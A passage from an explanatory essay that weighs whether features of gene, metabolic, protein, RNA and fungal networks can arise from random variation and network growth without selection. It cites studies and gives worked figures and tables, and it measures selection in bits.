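Bornholdt and Kauffman also compare the square-root law with data on cell types. The number of regulatory genes increases as the 1.26th power of the amount of DNA, so the law predicts that the number of cell types will increase as the 0.63rd power. In real organisms, the exponent is about 0.88. They consider this reasonably close, but a hundredfold increase in DNA would mean 18 times as many cell types with the predicted exponent and 58 times as many with the observed one. They also consider the law's estimate of about 285 human cell types a success. That estimate assumes 81,000 functional genes. With the 23,000 genes measured in the white-blood-cell experiment, the law gives about 150.

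### Are real gene networks critical?

The claim about criticality has held up better. Bornholdt and Kauffman report that Daniels and colleagues (2018) examined 67 Boolean models of real cell networks and found almost all of them to be critical. In an experimental study of 1,200 yeast strains, each missing one gene, the spread of changes in gene activity suggested that each changed gene changes 0.89 others on average, which is slightly on the ordered side of critical. At that rate, removing one gene would change about nine genes on average, including the one removed.

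More recent work puts many gene networks further into the ordered region. Most published models include nodes for outside signals, such as a hormone, which have no inputs from other nodes in the network. *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* reports that these nodes make a model look more sensitive to changes than it is, and that correcting for them moves most models toward order. For example, if a model lets each signal copy itself from one step to the next, every signal node passes on exactly one change, which pulls the average number of changes passed on toward 1. Researchers may also be more likely to publish models with near-critical dynamics, which would make criticality look more common than it is.

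Kauffman's ensemble cannot explain near-critical dynamics in real cells, because it is critical only for particular combinations of K and p. Something else has to keep real networks near the boundary between order and chaos. In a simulation that Bornholdt and Kauffman describe, selection did this. Researchers mutated both ordered and chaotic networks and kept the mutants that gained a single new attractor. Over many generations, both kinds of network became critical, although nobody had selected for criticality.

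Specific behaviour is much rarer in random networks than order is. Bornholdt and Kauffman cite a study of the yeast cell cycle, the steps by which a yeast cell grows and divides. A Boolean model with 11 nodes allows 5.39 × 10⁵⁷ networks, and 5.11 × 10³⁴ of them go through the right sequence of states. Evolution therefore had an enormous number of solutions available, but they make up only about one in 10²³ of the possible networks. Finding one takes about 76 bits of selection, in the terms used earlier for training data.

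### Rules that one input can settle

Real gene networks also have more canalizing rules, in which one input can fix the output alone, than random ones do. With two inputs, most random rules are canalizing, but the share drops quickly as the number of inputs grows. Counting the rules directly, and leaving out constant ones, gives these figures:

| Inputs | Possible rules | Canalizing rules | Share |
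|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| 3 | 256 | 118 | 46% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 3,512 | 5.4% |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | 1,292,274 | 0.03% |

In models that experts have built from experimental data, nearly all the rules are canalizing, and most are "nested canalizing". In a nested rule, one input can determine the output, and if it doesn't, a second input can, and so on through all the inputs. For example, in the rule "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃", the output is 1 if x₁ is 1. If x₁ is 0, a 0 from either of the others makes the output 0.

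Nested rules could explain why real networks are close to critical. If all the rules in a network are nested canalizing rules with a random structure, changing one gene changes exactly one other on average, however many inputs the genes have. With unrestricted rules and p = 0.5, it changes K/2 others on average, where K is the number of inputs per gene. Random networks with nested rules therefore already have near-critical dynamics, but this doesn't explain why the rules in real networks are nested.

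*Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* discusses three possible answers. Selection may have favoured organisms that develop normally despite mutations and changes in their surroundings. It may also have favoured networks that usually hide the effects of mutations but expose them under stress, which could speed up adaptation. Or the chemistry of gene regulation may produce such rules by itself. For example, if two proteins have to bind to DNA together to switch on a gene, the gene follows an AND rule, and the absence of either protein keeps it off. If chemistry does produce mostly such rules, selection would have had few others to choose from.

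Part of the pattern may arise because some researchers assume nested canalizing rules when their data are too sparse to determine the rules completely. Canalization makes a whole basin more robust, so a small change usually leaves the network heading for the same attractor. But it also pushes the attractors closer together, which makes them less stable than the rest of their basins.

### How the answer changes with the baseline

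Kadelka and Murrugarra (2024), in *Canalization reduces the nonlinearity of regulation in biological networks*, show how much a comparison between real and random networks depends on which properties they share. They wanted to explain an earlier finding that simple formulas predict the behaviour of gene networks unusually well. The simplest kind of formula adds up a separate effect for each input. This works perfectly for a gene that copies one input, fairly well for AND, and not at all for XOR, where neither input has any effect on average. More complicated formulas also include the joint effects of two or three inputs.

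Kadelka and Murrugarra measured the prediction error for 110 gene networks and for random versions of each, all with the original wiring.

| Also kept from the real network | Result |
|---|---|
| Each rule's share of 1s | The real networks were easier to predict |
| How many inputs of each rule are canalizing, one after another | Almost no difference |
| Both | Almost no difference |

The second and third baselines show that canalization explains nearly all of the difference in predictability between real and random networks. From the first baseline alone, one might conclude that evolution had favoured predictable networks. With formulas for the joint effects of three inputs, the real networks were still slightly easier to predict than random versions that kept both properties.

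When a baseline fixes many properties, the random networks can vary so little that they have to resemble the real one. Kadelka and Murrugarra checked for this in the 29 networks with at most 15 genes. The number of attractors varied about as much among the random versions in all three cases, so a lack of variation probably doesn't explain the match.

The last two baselines include canalization, so we can use them to study its effects but not its origin. Predictability probably didn't have to be selected for separately, but canalization may have required selection.

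### Do metabolic networks need selection for their hubs?

In a metabolic network, the nodes are chemical substances, and two are linked if a reaction turns one into the other. Most substances have only a few links, but a few, called hubs, have many. In the bacterium *E. coli*, water has 302 links and NAD⁺, a molecule that carries electrons, has 141. The degree distribution, the number of nodes with each number of links, roughly follows a power law with an exponent of about 2.2, so nodes with twice as many links are between four and five times rarer.

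Some biologists have suggested that hubs are an advantage, for example because a network with hubs survives the loss of random nodes. In *The Blind Watchmaker Network*, Minnhagen and Bernhardsson (2008) argue that selection played little or no role in producing hubs. They represent each node as a box and each end of a link as a ball, and ask how the balls are distributed over the boxes if every arrangement is equally likely.

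The answer depends on what counts as an arrangement. If only the contents of the boxes matter, the number of nodes with k links is proportional to e^(−bk)/k, where b depends on the average number of links. Minnhagen and Bernhardsson also count the order in which the balls arrived, because a real network forms one link at a time, and this changes the formula to e^(−bk)/k². When they also require the network to be connected and allow only one link between any two nodes, the result is close to a power law with an exponent of 2.1.

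They compared this model with 107 metabolic networks, using only the number of nodes and links in each. The distributions agreed closely. *E. coli* has six substances with more than 100 links, and the random networks had 5.3 on average. The largest mismatch was in nodes with a single link, which are much rarer in real metabolism. After they adjusted the model for the number of these nodes alone, the match was nearly perfect.

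The baseline does not contain the real degree distribution, so the match is informative. But the power law depends on counting time orders separately, which is a choice about what to sample, like those in the first section. Minnhagen and Bernhardsson justify this choice by saying that every step-by-step process has an order. That is true, but it doesn't mean evolution made all orders equally likely.

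Basler, Grimbs and colleagues (2011), in *Evolutionary significance of metabolic network properties*, reached the opposite conclusion using a different baseline. The usual way to randomize a metabolic network is to swap products between pairs of reactions. Every node keeps its number of links, so the randomized networks have the same degree distribution as the real one and can't show whether that distribution is unusual. Swapping also creates impossible reactions, in which atoms appear from nothing. Basler and colleagues instead replaced reactions only with ones in which the atoms balance.

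They applied this method to six species, from bacteria to humans. The degree distribution of each real network differed from that of its random versions, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁷. The choice of baseline also reversed the result for the "small-world" property, which combines short paths between nodes with many links among each node's neighbours:

| Baseline | Paths in the real networks | Links among neighbours in the real networks | Conclusion |
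|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions exchange products | Longer than in random networks | Fewer | The opposite of a small world |
| Atoms must balance | Shorter | More | A small world |

The second baseline is more realistic, but the energy changes of its reactions still vary about 3.5 times as much as those of real *E. coli* reactions. With the usual method, they vary 56 times as much. Basler and colleagues treat any remaining difference from the baseline as a sign of evolutionary pressure. That difference could also come from physical limits that the baseline leaves out, such as electric charge, or from accidents of history.

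The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. A p-value of 10⁻¹⁷ means that a difference is almost certainly real, but it can still be small. Minnhagen and Bernhardsson's model also didn't match the real networks exactly until they adjusted it. In addition, they count links by substance, while Basler and colleagues count them by reaction. Random assembly may well explain the general pattern of many small nodes and a few hubs, with chemistry, history or selection explaining the details.

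### Small circuits and modules as by-products

Gene networks contain some small circuits, called motifs, more often than random networks do. One is the feed-forward loop, in which gene A regulates genes B and C, and B also regulates C. Another is the bi-fan, in which two genes each regulate the same two others. *Topology of molecular interaction networks* (Winterbach, Van Mieghem and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual interpretation, that a motif is common because it gives the organism an advantage. Some motifs can, for example, delay a signal or speed up a response, and engineers use similar circuits in electronics.

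But motifs may also be by-products of how networks grow. When a cell divides, it sometimes copies a gene twice by mistake, and at first the new copy has the same connections as the original. If a gene that regulates five others is duplicated, the two copies share all five targets. The five targets form ten pairs, and each pair makes a bi-fan with the two copies, so one duplication creates ten bi-fans. Mutations later remove some of the connections and add others.

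The usual baseline for motifs is the same network rewired at random, with each gene keeping its number of connections. Rewiring separates duplicate genes from their shared targets, so bi-fans become rarer and the real network seems to have an excess of them. The comparison can show that the network is not randomly wired, but not whether selection or duplication is the cause. A better baseline would be random networks grown by duplication and loss. These would already include the bi-fans that duplication produces, so if real networks had even more, selection would be a more plausible explanation.

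*Network morphospace* (Avena-Koenigsberger, Goñi and colleagues, 2015) discusses the view that motifs and modules are "spandrels", features that arise as side effects of something else. Hierarchy, modules and short paths are common in networks as different as cells, brains and the internet. One explanation is that mathematics and the way networks grow leave few other possibilities. Another is that most of these networks transmit or process information, so similar demands may have shaped them.

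Wang and Zhang (2007), in *In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks*, tested this idea on modules, which are groups of nodes with many links inside the group and few to the outside. They studied a network of yeast proteins that bind to one another. The yeast network scored 0.656 on a standard measure of modularity, while 500 randomly rewired versions averaged 0.547. The difference was 47 times the standard deviation of the rewired networks' scores.

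Some of the modularity came from the way biologists record their data. If an experiment finds a group of proteins stuck together, some databases list every pair in the group as linked, which automatically creates a module. When Wang and Zhang left out such links, the difference fell to 27 standard deviations, which is still far too large to be due to chance.

Even so, the modules seemed to have little to do with function. Whether two proteins shared a function explained less than 0.1% of the variation in whether they belonged to the same module. Yeast modules were also no more similar to fruit fly modules than random groups were. Missing or false links in the data would weaken both relationships, so these results do not prove that the modules have no function. But Wang and Zhang also simulated networks that grew by gene duplication, without selection for modules, and these too were more modular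 than their rewired versions.

High modularity compared with rewired networks is therefore weak evidence of selection. A copied protein binds to the same partners as the original, which makes that part of the network more tightly connected even without selection. The simulation shows that duplication is enough to produce modules, but not that it produced the ones in yeast.

### Simple growth rules and fungal networks

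In *Minimal branching and fusion morphogenesis approaches biological multi-objective optimality*, Lucas, Bisot and colleagues (2026) measured how well fungal networks work relative to the resources they use, which none of the comparisons above does. The body of a fungus is mostly a network of thin filaments that has to carry nutrients, survive damage and reach new food with a limited amount of material.

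Their model grows a flat network from a central point. At each step, every tip either extends or splits into two. If another filament lies ahead within ten units of length, the tip stops with a fixed probability. If it reaches the filament instead, it fuses with it and forms a loop. Growth does not depend on how well the network works, and it ends when the filaments reach a set total length. This length measures the resources a network uses, and it is the same for every simulated network.

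Lucas and colleagues scored the networks on three tasks:

- Exploration is the area within a short distance of any filament, as a share of the area that the filaments would cover if they never came close to one another.
- Robustness is how much of the network stays connected as random pieces are removed.
- Transport is how easily a current would flow from one side of the network to the other if the filaments were electrical wires.

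These aims conflict. A network that branches like a tree reaches a large area, but one cut disconnects everything beyond it. Loops provide detours and improve transport, but they use filament that could have reached new ground. Lucas and colleagues therefore looked for the Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network beats on all three tasks.

The simulation grew three networks for each combination of two settings, the probability of splitting and the probability of stopping. The Pareto front of these networks was close to that of 253 real fungal networks. The simulated networks also covered a similar range, from tree-like networks suited to exploration to loopy ones suited to transport. Simple growth rules can therefore produce networks about as good as the fungi's on these measures, even though the rules don't reward good performance.

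The baseline does not use any of the three scores, but its filaments extend, split, stop and fuse as real fungal filaments do, and evolution may have shaped this way of growing. The result therefore shows how little selection would have to adjust once filaments grow this way. Lucas and colleagues suggest that evolution may have tuned a few growth settings instead of the layout of the whole network.

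The Pareto front also consists of the best simulated networks from a search over many settings. A network grown with arbitrary settings could do worse. A fungus that needs good transport still needs settings that produce loops, and evolution or some other process has to select them.

It may also not be very difficult to get close to the front. Lucas and colleagues tested plain grids, which neither grow nor evolve, and their front was close to the other two. The scores treat all filaments as equally thick, so a fungus that thickens its busiest routes doesn't score any better. A measure that included thickness might separate real fungi more clearly from grids and from simple growth.

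## Does random genetic variation favour well-adapted forms?

Mutations are random in the sense that they happen whether or not they would help the organism, but some effects are far more common than others. A mutation changes the genotype, which is a genetic sequence. Selection acts on the phenotype, the form or behaviour that develops from the genotype. The genotype-phenotype map is the rule that connects the two, and it plays the same role as the parameter-function map does for neural networks.

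The best-studied example is RNA, a molecule similar to DNA. An RNA strand is a chain of four kinds of building block, usually written as letters, and it folds as some letters bond to others. In *The arrival of the frequent*, Schaper and Louis (2014) calculated the folded structure of every possible 20-letter sequence. The approximately 1.1 trillion sequences form only 11,219 structures, and most sequences fold into a small minority of those structures. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* reports similar unevenness in models where one sequence can take several forms.

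If the sequences for each structure were scattered at random, a mutation would produce any given structure with a probability equal to that structure's share of all sequences. In RNA this is only roughly true, because similar sequences tend to have similar neighbours. Nearly a quarter of the other structures, including some quite frequent ones, could not be reached from one common structure by any single mutation.

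### The arrival of the frequent

Schaper and Louis worked out how long a population has to wait for a new form. Suppose there are N individuals with L letters each, and every letter mutates with probability μ per generation. This gives about NLμ mutations per generation. If a share φ of them produce the new form, there is a 50% chance that it will have appeared after

T = ln 2 / (NLμφ)

generations. The formula assumes a genetically diverse population. In a large, uniform one, extra individuals mostly repeat the same mutations, so the wait is longer, but it is still inversely proportional to φ.

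Appearing once is not enough, because most new mutants die out by chance. A standard result is that a mutant with a small advantage takes over the population (biologists say it "fixes") with a probability of about twice that advantage. Consider 100,000 individuals with 100 letters each and a mutation rate of one in a million, which makes ten mutations per generation. Two better forms are possible, and the fitter one arises a thousand times less often:

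| | Common form | Rare form |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage over the present form | 1% | 10% |
| Share of mutations that produce it | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Average time between appearances | 1,000 generations | 1 million generations |
| Chance that one new mutant takes over | about 2% | about 18% |
| Average wait for a mutant that takes over | 50,000 generations | about 5.6 million generations |

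The common form takes over first about 99% of the time, even though the rare form has ten times the advantage. If the rare form took over every time it appeared, it would still take over first only about one time in 21. Schaper and Louis call this effect the "arrival of the frequent".

The result depends on how many mutations the population produces. With 10,000 times as many individuals, the rare, fitter form would appear every 100 generations. A common mutant would need about 2,000 generations to spread through a population that large, so the fitter form would very probably overtake it. Even if the common form takes over first, the fitter form can still replace it later if a mutation leads from the common form to the fitter one and conditions stay the same for long enough.

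In one of Schaper and Louis's simulations, a population of 1,000 started with one 12-letter RNA structure and could reach two fitter ones, one of which arose about 45 times as often as the other. No single mutation led from the common structure to the rare one. The common structure was much more likely to take over, even when the rare one was much fitter. In uniform populations, it also benefited from appearing in bursts, because the same sequence kept producing the same mutant.

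With 20 letters, the differences were far larger. A population of 100 found the most frequent structures in about 1,000 generations, but after two billion generations it had still not found about 43% of the structures within reach. Schaper and Louis estimate that finding them all would take over ten trillion generations.

Common forms aren't necessarily better adapted. The bias towards them speeds up adaptation if they happen to be fitter and hinders it otherwise. So we need to know which forms are common and whether they tend to be well adapted.

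### Proteins that assemble themselves

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) argue in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* that the forms random genetic variation commonly produces are simple and often symmetric. They expect this because the upper limit on an output's probability, which also applies to neural networks, allows only simple outputs to be very frequent.

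Their main example is protein complexes, in which several protein molecules stick together. They examined 34,287 complexes from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of molecular structures. They measured the complexity of each arrangement by the smallest number of different binding surfaces that would produce it. Among complexes with six units, the most frequent arrangements were simple and highly symmetric, and symmetric arrangements made up a far larger share than they do among all possible arrangements.

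Johnston and colleagues modelled proteins as square tiles to find out what variation alone would produce. A genome lists the labels on the sides of up to 16 kinds of tile. There are 64 labels, and they stick together in fixed pairs (1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on), except for two that stick to nothing. Assembly starts with one tile and continues until no more tiles can attach.

Suppose a tile has label 1 on top and label 2 on the right, these two labels stick together, and its other sides stick to nothing. Four copies of the tile, each rotated so that its 1 sticks to the previous tile's 2, form a 2 × 2 square. This takes only one match between two sides of one kind of tile, which happens by chance about once in 64 times. Building the square from four different kinds of tile takes four matches, which is about 64³, or 260,000, times less likely for any particular placement of the labels. Symmetric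 shapes can reuse the same match in several places, so more genomes produce them.

Johnston and colleagues then simulated evolution with selection for shapes of exactly 16 tiles. There are 13,079,255 such shapes. The 17 most symmetric are about one in 770,000 of them, yet they made up around 30% of the shapes that took over. Selection can't explain why symmetric shapes were so common, because all 16-tile shapes were equally fit in the simulation.

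Each 16-tile shape's frequency in a separate sample of 100 million random genomes, without evolution, closely predicted how often it took over. The relationship between frequency and complexity was similar under other mutation rates and when each shape had a random fitness. Johnston and colleagues compare evolution with neural network training, which can find functions with roughly the same probabilities as random sampling does.

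The frequencies of real protein complexes fell with complexity in much the same way as those of the tile shapes. Johnston and colleagues think the match is so close partly by luck, because the model is crude, but they still consider biased variation the main explanation for symmetry in protein complexes. The simulation shows that biased variation would be enough to produce this symmetry. However, symmetric complexes might also be more stable or work better, and the database comparison can't separate these causes. Symmetric complexes may also be easier to crystallise, which would increase their share of the database.

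In *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly*, Agrawal, Bohlin and Louis (2026) extended the model to cubes. They drew a billion random sets of labels, and about 17 million of these each reliably built one finite shape. Again, the probability of a shape fell roughly exponentially with its complexity.

Symmetry alone did not determine how common a shape was. A row of four cubes is just as symmetric as a flat square of four, but needs more information. The square needs only one kind of cube because it closes on itself, while the row needs three. A row of identical cubes would keep growing, so it needs special end pieces, and the two middle cubes must differ because no label sticks to itself.

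A design that reuses a few parts is both efficient and easy for evolution to find. For example, many viruses build their shells from repeated copies of a few proteins, so they need less genetic material than if every piece were different. This is probably the clearest case in which random variation favours an efficient feature. But it is hard to tell whether such designs are common because they are useful or because evolution finds them easily, and Agrawal and colleagues leave the question open.

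Johnston and colleagues also tested a model of the yeast cell cycle with 60 equations and 156 adjustable values. They drew five million random sets of values, multiplying each normal value by a random factor between 0.25 and 2. For each set, they recorded whether the concentration of one important protein complex was rising or falling at 50 points in the cycle. Simple patterns were by far the most frequent, and the pattern of normal yeast was both the simplest and the most frequent.

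This is weaker evidence than the tile model provides, because the draws kept the evolved wiring and stayed fairly close to the evolved values. In the Boolean yeast model from the previous section, where the wiring varied too, the right sequence of states was extremely rare.

### RNA shapes in nature

RNA allows a more direct comparison, because databases contain many natural RNAs and a computer can fold any number of random sequences. In *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021) studied RNAs that don't code for proteins but have functions of their own. They grouped structures into broad shapes, ignoring details such as loop length, so that the same shape would occur often enough to be counted.

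Folding randomly chosen sequences favours shapes that many sequences fold into, whereas picking at random from a list of all possible shapes favours none. If natural shapes look like the first kind of sample but not the second, this bias has probably affected which shapes exist in nature.

RNA sequences 126 letters long have about 10¹² possible broad shapes, but the RNAcentral database contained only 68 of them, all among the 96 that random sequences produce most often. Across the six lengths in the study, a thousand to a million random sequences were enough to find essentially every natural shape. A shape's frequency in the random samples also predicted its frequency in the database, with correlations from 0.86 to 0.95 on a logarithmic scale.

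Johnston and colleagues found a similar result with complete structures of 30 letters. The database they used contained only 17,603 of about three million possible structures. The correlation between natural and random frequencies was lower, at 0.71, as one might expect from a more detailed comparison with fewer examples of each structure.

These comparisons assume that a database reflects how common shapes are in nature. The cloverleaf of transfer RNA, a heavily studied molecule that helps to build proteins, was the one shape clearly overrepresented in RNAcentral. The same software also predicted the folds of both the natural and the random sequences, so any bias in the software would make them look more alike. Dingle and colleagues found similar patterns in another database, Rfam, where structures are determined by comparing related sequences instead of by folding software.

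The match has two possible explanations. The rarer shapes may never have arisen during evolution, so selection could act only on the common ones. Or the broad shape may matter little for an RNA's function, so selection for other features left the shapes at about their random frequencies. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* that common structures may be reasonably fit because small structural differences often have little effect on function. Under either explanation, selection did not have to favour these shapes over the other 10¹² to make them common.

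Natural selection still had to find sequences that work, because a random sequence may easily have the same shape as a useful RNA but is unlikely to do that RNA's job.

### Dawkins's biomorphs

In *The Blind Watchmaker*, the biologist Richard Dawkins used computer drawings called biomorphs to demonstrate the power of selection. A computer produced random variants of a figure, Dawkins picked one as the parent of the next generation, and within fairly few generations he could steer the figures toward shapes he wanted. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, used the same model to study the variants themselves.

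A biomorph has nine genes, each a whole number. The ninth gene sets the number of drawing stages, and the other eight set the directions and lengths of the lines. The first stage draws a vertical line, and each later stage adds two branches to the end of every line from the previous stage. Martin and colleagues allowed seven values for each of the first eight genes and eight values for the ninth, which makes 7⁸ × 8 = 46,118,408 genotypes. They drew all of them, and simple figures appeared most often.

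The drawing rules explain why. A figure with one stage uses only one of the first eight genes, so the other seven can have any value. Each additional stage brings more genes into use:

| Drawing stages | Line genes in use | Genotypes for each setting of those genes | Genes that can mutate without any effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 823,543 | 7 of 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 16,807 | 5 of 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 343 | 3 of 9 |
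| 4 | 7 | 7 | 1 of 9 |
| 5 to 8 | 8 | 1 | none |

(Some figures have more genotypes than this, because different settings can draw the same lines.)

The last column shows that simple figures are also more robust to mutation. At each of the first three steps down the table, the number of genotypes falls by a factor of 49 and two more genes become sensitive. Robustness therefore rises with the logarithm of a figure's frequency, which Srivastava and colleagues list as a common property of genotype-phenotype maps. If genotypes for the same form were scattered at random, robustness would be much lower. A form produced by one in a million genotypes would survive only about one mutation in a million.

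Robustness is useful to an organism that is already well adapted, since most mutations that change it would do harm. It can also help evolution, because the many genotypes of a frequent form can together reach a greater variety of new forms. Johnston and colleagues also suggest that robust parts can more easily acquire additional functions without losing their old ones. Random variation therefore favours one useful property without selection for it, although robustness also protects poorly adapted forms from change.

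At high mutation rates, selection can strengthen this advantage. A robust form may outcompete a fitter but more fragile one because fewer of its offspring carry harmful mutations, an effect called "survival of the flattest". This effect requires both forms to have already appeared, whereas in the arrival of the frequent, the fitter form appears too late or never.

Martin and colleagues also simulated populations that could evolve toward either of two fitter biomorphs. Over a range of fitness values, the more frequent biomorph took over first even though the other was fitter. The simulation shows that bias can outweigh selection in the model Dawkins used to illustrate selection's power, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real organisms. Martin and colleagues say that such bias does not remove the need for selection.

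The structure of a genotype-phenotype map can also help populations reach the fittest form. Srivastava and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Greenbury and colleagues, who gave forms random fitness values in three biologically realistic maps. Mutations with no effect let a population move through many genotypes without losing fitness, which opened paths to the fittest form.

However, a population may not find a path in time, even if one exists. Dawkins had trouble recreating an insect-like biomorph because the few short paths to it were hidden among a huge number of others.

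### Are the best forms simple?

The evidence so far shows a bias toward simple forms. This bias would also favour well-adapted forms if the best forms are often simple. Dingle (2022), in *Optima and Simplicity in Nature*, gives a reason to think they are, based on descriptional complexity.

Suppose we want the best shape of a given size. We can describe it without drawing it: "list all shapes of this size, score each one, and take the winner." The description is short if both the list and the scoring rule are easy to state. As a formula,

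K(shape) ≤ K(list) + K(scoring rule) + K(rank) + constant,

where the rank is 1 for the best shape. For example, if we score strings of 100 bits by their number of 1s, the winner is a string of 100 ones. The next 100 places go to strings with a single 0, and it takes about seven more bits to say which of these we mean.

Dingle argues that many problems in nature have short scoring rules, because they come from physical laws. A sphere, for instance, has the smallest surface area for its volume, which minimises heat loss.

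He also concludes that the best shape for one purpose is unusually likely to be the best for another. If the best string for each of two purposes were chosen independently at random from all 100-bit strings, the two would match with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. If both were chosen from only the thousand simplest strings, the probability would be one in a thousand. In simplified protein models, the folds that the most sequences produce are also the most stable, the fastest to form and highly robust to mutation.

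A random process that mostly produces simple forms should have the same advantage, since it often draws from the small set that contains the best form. But the argument has several weak points.

First, it applies equally to the worst form. In the example with 100 bits, the lowest-scoring string is 100 zeros, which is as simple as the highest-scoring one. If we scored strings by their number of 0s, the two would swap ranks. Dingle acknowledges this, and also that many simple forms are neither best nor worst. Knowing that a form is simple therefore raises the chance that it is optimal, but that chance usually starts near zero and remains small.

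The scoring rule can also be long, as in Dingle's example of assigning people to jobs. With 20 people and 20 jobs, the rule has to include 400 ratings of how well each person suits each job, so the best assignment can be complicated. Many biological problems probably have long scoring rules too. An antibody has to fit a particular virus, so its scoring rule includes the shape of part of that virus. The argument works better for general physical demands, such as saving material or losing little heat, than for fitting in with other molecules and organisms.

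A shape can also have a short description without being regular, like the digits of π. Dingle notes that chaotic systems, which are common in nature, might have optima of this kind. For small objects, the unknown constant in the formula can be larger than the whole description, which makes the formula uninformative.

Finally, the best form may be simple but still hard to produce, like AND for the two-input unit. In an example from economic data, Alaskandarani and Dingle wrote a 1 for each value above the series' average and a 0 for each value below it. A steadily rising series gives a run of 0s and then 1s. A run of 1s with a single 0 in the middle is equally simple by their measure, but about a thousand times rarer, because it needs one very low value among high ones.

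They also compared outputs of equal complexity. In three of their four systems, outputs that switched more often between 0 and 1 were exponentially rarer. If this holds more widely, a useful form with many regular alternations might seldom appear, even if it is simple.

Alaskandarani and Dingle point out that such exceptions don't affect the explanation of why symmetric forms are common overall. They do matter for Dingle's argument, which is about the best forms in particular. The argument gives a reason to expect some overlap between simple and optimal forms when the problem is simple. To learn whether variation favours the best form in a given case, one has to sample the map and measure how well the forms work.

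### Asymmetric brains

In a July 2022 letter, *Symmetry and asymmetry in biological structures*, Ocklenburg and Mundorf called Johnston and colleagues' view "too one-sided". They accepted that symmetric forms may arise easily, but argued that selection often favours asymmetry in complex structures such as brains. A large imaging study had found that 91.1% of regions in the human cortex differed significantly in surface area between the left and right sides. Asymmetry can help a brain do several things at once, save energy by not duplicating functions, and keep its two halves from interfering with each other.

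The percentage is less striking than it sounds, because the study included 17,141 people, enough for even tiny differences to be statistically significant. Still, the argument about function doesn't depend on the size of the anatomical differences. If asymmetry has these benefits, a bias toward symmetry favours the less useful form.

In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) did not dispute that asymmetry can be useful, but answered that their theory predicts simplicity, of which symmetry is only a special case. The branching of lungs and blood vessels, for instance, follows a simple rule but need not be symmetric. This is consistent with the later result on rows and squares of cubes, but it also makes the theory harder to test in organs, which have no agreed measure of complexity.

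Johnston and colleagues predicted that earlier forms should be simpler than later ones, because evolution has had less time to find rare variants, and that random mutations should tend to make structures simpler. They cite evidence from mammal teeth and the leaves of flowering plants. In a 2025 computer model of leaf development by Srivastava and colleagues, a bias toward simpler leaves could explain trends in leaf evolution even without selection.

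Both predictions are reasonable, but they don't distinguish well between theories. Complex organs usually evolve by additions to simpler ones, so most theories would predict that early forms tend to be simpler. A mutation that disables one step of development will often remove a part. Stronger evidence would be a match between the frequencies of particular forms in nature and in random samples, as with RNA, but testing for this requires a map from genes to organs that researchers can sample.

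The bias may also be weak for traits that depend on many genes with small effects, such as height, where populations usually contain plenty of variation in both directions. Johnston and colleagues accept that their argument may not apply to such traits and matters most for new forms over long periods.

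## When does a bias in random networks show that selection was not needed?

Kauffman's short cycles, the face-selective units in untrained vision networks and the simple shapes of natural RNA have all prompted the same argument:

1. Random networks commonly have property X.
2. Real or trained networks descend from an ensemble of such networks.
3. So selection need not explain X.

The first premise can be checked by counting, once researchers have fixed the ensemble and defined X. The second is literally true of most artificial networks, because their training starts from random weights. An animal, however, inherits a working gene network from its parents, with a few mutations, rather than starting with a randomly drawn one. In biology, the ensemble stands for what mutation would produce over a long time without selection, and researchers have to check how good an approximation it is. It seems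 to be a good one for RNA shapes, since their frequencies in random sequences predicted their frequencies in nature.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion can be false. The property may disappear unless selection maintains it, or real networks may have a much better version of it than random ones. The ensemble may also have the property only because selection or the researcher put it there.

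### Counting the cost in bits

"Commonly" needs a number. The bits of selection used earlier for training data, each of which discards half of the networks, work for any property. If a share p of random networks has the property, getting it by selection costs

−log₂(p) bits.

| Property | Probability in the ensemble | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing OR, for the two-input unit | 1 in 4 | 2 bits |
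| A one-in-a-million property | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 20 bits |
| One particular function of seven inputs, if all functions are equally likely | 1 in 2¹²⁸ | 128 bits |
| The same function, if random weights compute it once in a thousand draws | 1 in 1,000 | about 10 bits |

In the last row, the bias of the random weights has supplied about 118 of the 128 bits.

For two properties, the costs combine as

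cost(X and Y) = cost(X) + cost(Y, given X).

If X always brings Y with it, the last term is zero and Y needs no further selection. A baseline in which every network already has X lets us estimate the last term but not the first. Random gene networks that kept the canalizing rules of real ones, for example, showed that predictability needs almost no extra selection, but not how much selection canalization itself needs.

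The measure gives the least selection that would be enough to produce a property, so it doesn't show whether selection took place. A property that requires only two bits could easily arise by chance, but selection could also have produced it. The measure also ignores how hard the search is. MNIST is easy for gradient descent and requires roughly 2,060 bits of selection, while Paren's hidden parity is hard even though finding the right 10 of the 20 input bits requires only about 17.5.

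### Refining and keeping a common property

A property that comes in degrees has a different cost at each level. Xiong, Lancaster and colleagues (2019), in *Feed-forward regulation adaptively evolves via dynamics rather than topology*, modelled an example from gene regulation. A transcription factor is a protein that switches a gene on or off by attaching to a short stretch of DNA near it. In their model, this binding site has eight letters, and the protein still attaches weakly if two of them are wrong. The DNA that controls each gene has 137 possible positions for a site, each of which can be read in two directions, so there are 274 chances for one to appear. Treating these chances as independent gives the following costs:

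| Wrong letters | Expected number of sites in random DNA | Chance of at least one | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.05 | 65% | 0.6 bits |
| 1 | 0.10 | 9.5% | 3.4 bits |
| 0 | 0.004 | 0.4% | 7.9 bits |

A weak site arises easily by chance, but that doesn't explain a perfect one. Selection can improve a weak site one letter at a time, so when a modest version of a feature is common at random, the refined version can be much easier to reach.

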